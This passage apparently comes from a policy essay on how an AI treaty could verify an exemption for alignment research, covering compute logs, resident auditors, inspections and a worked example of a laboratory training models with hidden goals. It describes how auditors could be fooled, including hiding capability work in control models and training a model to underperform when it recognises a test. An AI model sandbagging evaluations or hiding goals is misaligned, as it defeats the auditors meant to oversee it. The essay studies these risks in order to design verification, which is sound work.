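An alignment laboratory could file a plan for each project before starting, then log every training run with its code, data and computing. Yearly reports would be too slow. MIRI's draft already requires members to update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, and the same interval would suit the logs. Reporting would have to be mandatory, and someone would have to read the reports, since few BWC officials look at those other countries submit.

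Registering research plans makes violations harder to excuse. Scher points out that if a registered laboratory did forbidden research, either the authorities must have misclassified its plan or the laboratory must have bypassed the process, which would itself be a flagrant violation. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review plans this way, though slowly.

Logs also allow a rough equivalent of the chemical stock check. Sixteen H100s running all year can perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If a laboratory with that many chips declares 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of exempt training, which would take about one week, inspectors can ask what the chips did for the other 51. The laboratory will often answer that they were running existing models, which is lawful but hard to confirm without monitoring the chips themselves.

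Scher's paper lists 28 possible measures for checking research restrictions. Eight target secret projects, twelve target declared organisations, five target the use of known chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Alignment laboratories would mostly face the measures for declared organisations, because he counts an organisation as high-risk if its lawful work resembles prohibited work.

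The resident auditor is probably the most useful of these measures for an exemption. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor who sees a team's work every day would notice things that an inspector who visits every two or three years could not. Software could read all the code and pass on only suspected violations, so that the auditor saw fewer trade secrets. A laboratory might also have to produce statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden work was under way. Most of the staff at Biopreparat could have signed such a statement honestly, and Scher admits that the measure would do little against a competent cheat.

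The book version of the treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, would use auditors employed by an international agency, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China provide them. The agency seems better for auditing alignment laboratories. The laboratories' records would show how to make models misbehave, and a government would be reluctant to show them to an auditor from its main rival.

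Inspectors could also test models for gains in capability that the declared work doesn't explain. If computing and algorithms are both supposed to stay fixed, a sudden improvement is a reason to investigate. Scher treats a surprising score as grounds for further questions, not as proof, because researchers cannot yet predict well how a given change in training will affect a model, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

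All of this assumes that the authorities know the laboratory exists. For hidden projects, Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. He cites the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

### Updating the rules and settling disputes

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general of the technical body could change the computing thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. An exemption could use the same procedure to update its list of excluded results, which would avoid delays like the two-year one in listing the Novichoks.

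When the technical body lists a new method, the treaty should require laboratories to report, without penalty, the work they have already done with it. The OPCW left out this duty in 2020. Without it, the authorities would know who used a dangerous technique after the listing but not who had already mastered it.

Quick changes make work harder for honest researchers, who might find in April that a project approved in March had become illegal. The changes would also be easy to undo, since either the United States or China could let any of them lapse.

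For disputes, the same draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time that the CWC allows. For inspections, the CWC rule would suit an exemption better than the draft's requirement of consensus. Under the CWC rule, only a three-quarters majority can stop an inspection, so on a council of two, both members would have to vote against it. The United States could then send inspectors to a Chinese alignment laboratory over China's objection, and China could do the same to an American one.

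The draft allows up to twenty such inspections a year in each country. If governments used a few of them every year on minor doubts, a request would not become the grave accusation it is now under the CWC. The draft also cuts the wait for access from five days to 24 hours. But a laboratory could still delete files in a day, so the logs would have to be stored where it could not alter them. Scher mentions a digitally signed ledger of a company's code as one option.

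Wasil and colleagues describe how Syria lost some of its rights under the CWC after it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors. A similar penalty under an AI treaty, suspending a whole country's alignment exemption, would punish its honest laboratories along with the one that cheated and slow research that everyone needs. It would be better to close the laboratory that cheated and move its legitimate projects elsewhere.

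### One application from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory in Varnia, the invented country used earlier, wants to know whether existing tools can catch a model that hides its aims during a long task. It applies to train twenty versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. Ten would have a hidden goal, and the other ten would be controls trained on similar text without the goal.

The reviewers ask what result would show that the tools had failed, whether the team plans to attack its own detector, and why it needs this model. A team trying to cheat might answer that the model plans too poorly to deceive anyone for long, and ask permission to improve its planning first. Even if that is true, the reviewers should refuse or send the project to the national site, because better planning is the kind of gain the treaty is meant to prevent.

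The laboratory then justifies its budget. Training one version on a billion fragments of text takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each fragment. Twenty versions take 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The laboratory asks for its full allowance of 10<sup>22</sup>, which leaves 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> for failed runs and repeats. This 16 per cent margin is modest for research, but it is forty times the compute the transformer took. MIRI's draft applies its reporting threshold to each run separately, so without the exemption's yearly budget the laboratory would probably not have to report any of this.

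The runs take about a week on sixteen H100s at the registered site, and the deceptive models have to stay there. An organization that wanted to cheat would run its early experiments on a few chips elsewhere and bring only the promising ideas to the site.

Each run goes into the log. The controls are the best place to hide capability work, because a sound experiment needs them and nobody expects interesting results from them. The laboratory could train each of the ten controls with a slightly different algorithm and learn which one worked best, and at a glance the log would show ten ordinary models.

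A resident auditor who compared the code should notice that the controls differ in ways the plan did not mention. The auditor could also test the controls. If the original model answers 60 per cent of a secret set of questions correctly and most controls score between 58 and 62, a control that scores 67 needs an explanation. But this laboratory specialises in models that conceal things, so it could train the improved control to answer badly whenever it recognised a test. If the auditor found out, the laboratory could say that this was part of the experiment. The auditor should therefore have the right to retrain copies of any model, because retraining sometimes brings out an ability that ordinary questions miss.

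Finally, the laboratory submits its paper for review before publication. The reviewers might let it report which tools failed but require it to leave out how it trained the hidden goal into the model. A laboratory that was cheating would leave its best training algorithm out of the paper, so the reviewers would not see it. The people who wrote the code would still know about it, which is one reason to reward informants.

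An honest laboratory could also have trouble at this stage. Suppose one of its control models accidentally learns as much as the others with half the computation. MIRI's draft provides a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. But if a report might end the project or lead to prosecution, the team has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the exemption should protect laboratories that report promptly.

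### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Members of the CWC could destroy their declared stockpiles under inspection, but nobody can destroy a training method once it has leaked. The American government classed encryption as a munition for decades, yet in the 1990s activists spread the algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Reviewers who wrongly refuse a project can approve it the following year, but they cannot take back a method released by a project they wrongly approved, which is a reason for caution in doubtful cases. However, easy copying also has a benefit that chemical defence lacks. Every soldier needs a separate mask, whereas a good test for deception can be given to every developer in the world at almost no cost, and too much secrecy would waste that advantage.

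A piece of alignment research can be both a protection and something the treaty restricts, but the two are easier to separate in some kinds of research than in others. A laboratory can publish a test for hidden goals without releasing a better model, but it cannot do the same with a training method that makes models both more obedient and more useful. The CWC caps the amount of chemical agent a state may hold for protective purposes but does not limit masks and detectors. An exemption for alignment research could likewise be broad for tests and narrow for training methods. The distinction would be imperfect, because developers can reward a model during training for passing a test.

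Private companies employ most of the experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Chemical companies that admit OPCW inspectors don't make their money from nerve agents, but AI companies sell capability, so the forbidden result of an alignment project may also be a company's next product. This gives its managers a motive to cheat even if their government has none. But employees of a private company can resign and talk, which Soviet weapons scientists could not do safely. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that some would.

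AI also changes much faster than chemistry. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a compute budget of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would achieve as much after three years, the interval between review conferences in MIRI's draft, as 27 times that budget does now. A working treaty should slow this progress. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automating research could offset that reduction, because AI agents are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. However, governments could monitor AI agents closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

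### No exemption, a narrow one or a broad one

MIRI's draft shows that a treaty can do without an exemption. It already permits research that does not raise capability, so an exemption would mainly benefit alignment projects that raise it, and those projects would be the best cover for cheating. A covert AI programme could use the word "alignment" as Biopreparat's staff used the word "defence". Without an exemption, though, officials would still have to decide which capability-raising alignment projects to allow, and they would have no agreed criteria.

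Supporters of a broad exemption can argue that safety research helps an agreement last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier increasingly quickly, leaving the other side less time to respond. Deterring such a project takes more and more monitoring, until the cost exceeds what a country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries carry out matched safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting.

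Gan says these numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the main difficulty, which is that safety research can raise capability by accident or disguise capability work. In the model, safety research adds only to knowledge about safety. The model also gives a reason to prefer rules that are inexpensive to monitor. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, a gain of almost thirteen months, compared with less than seven from safety research. If the cost doubles, the agreement is not worth making. A broad exemption meant to prolong an agreement could therefore shorten it by adding the cost of having inspectors judge thousands of doubtful projects.

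*Against racing to AGI* discusses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith that suggests a better standard. Safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, while AI research in general advances the frontier of what systems can do. An exempt project is worthwhile if it extends the safe range by more than it advances the frontier. Nobody can measure either quantity precisely, but the comparison explains why a detector that makes models no more capable has a stronger claim to permission than a training method that slightly extends both the safe range and the frontier.

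A narrow exemption would follow that order. It would freely allow registered laboratories to work on tests, detectors and deliberately misaligned versions of existing models, within the computing budget. Work on new training methods would go to the national site, under resident auditors, and reviewers would have to approve the methods before anyone published them or used them elsewhere. This is the most defensible of the three choices because it covers most of what alignment researchers can usefully do in the first years of a halt and gives inspectors relatively few difficult projects to watch.

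A narrow exemption would also slow some of the most valuable work. Under such an exemption, feedback training would have stayed at the national site for years, and researchers elsewhere could not have built on the results. The exemption would not let anyone train a model more capable than today's to test whether the new methods still worked, so governments would need a separate agreement for that.
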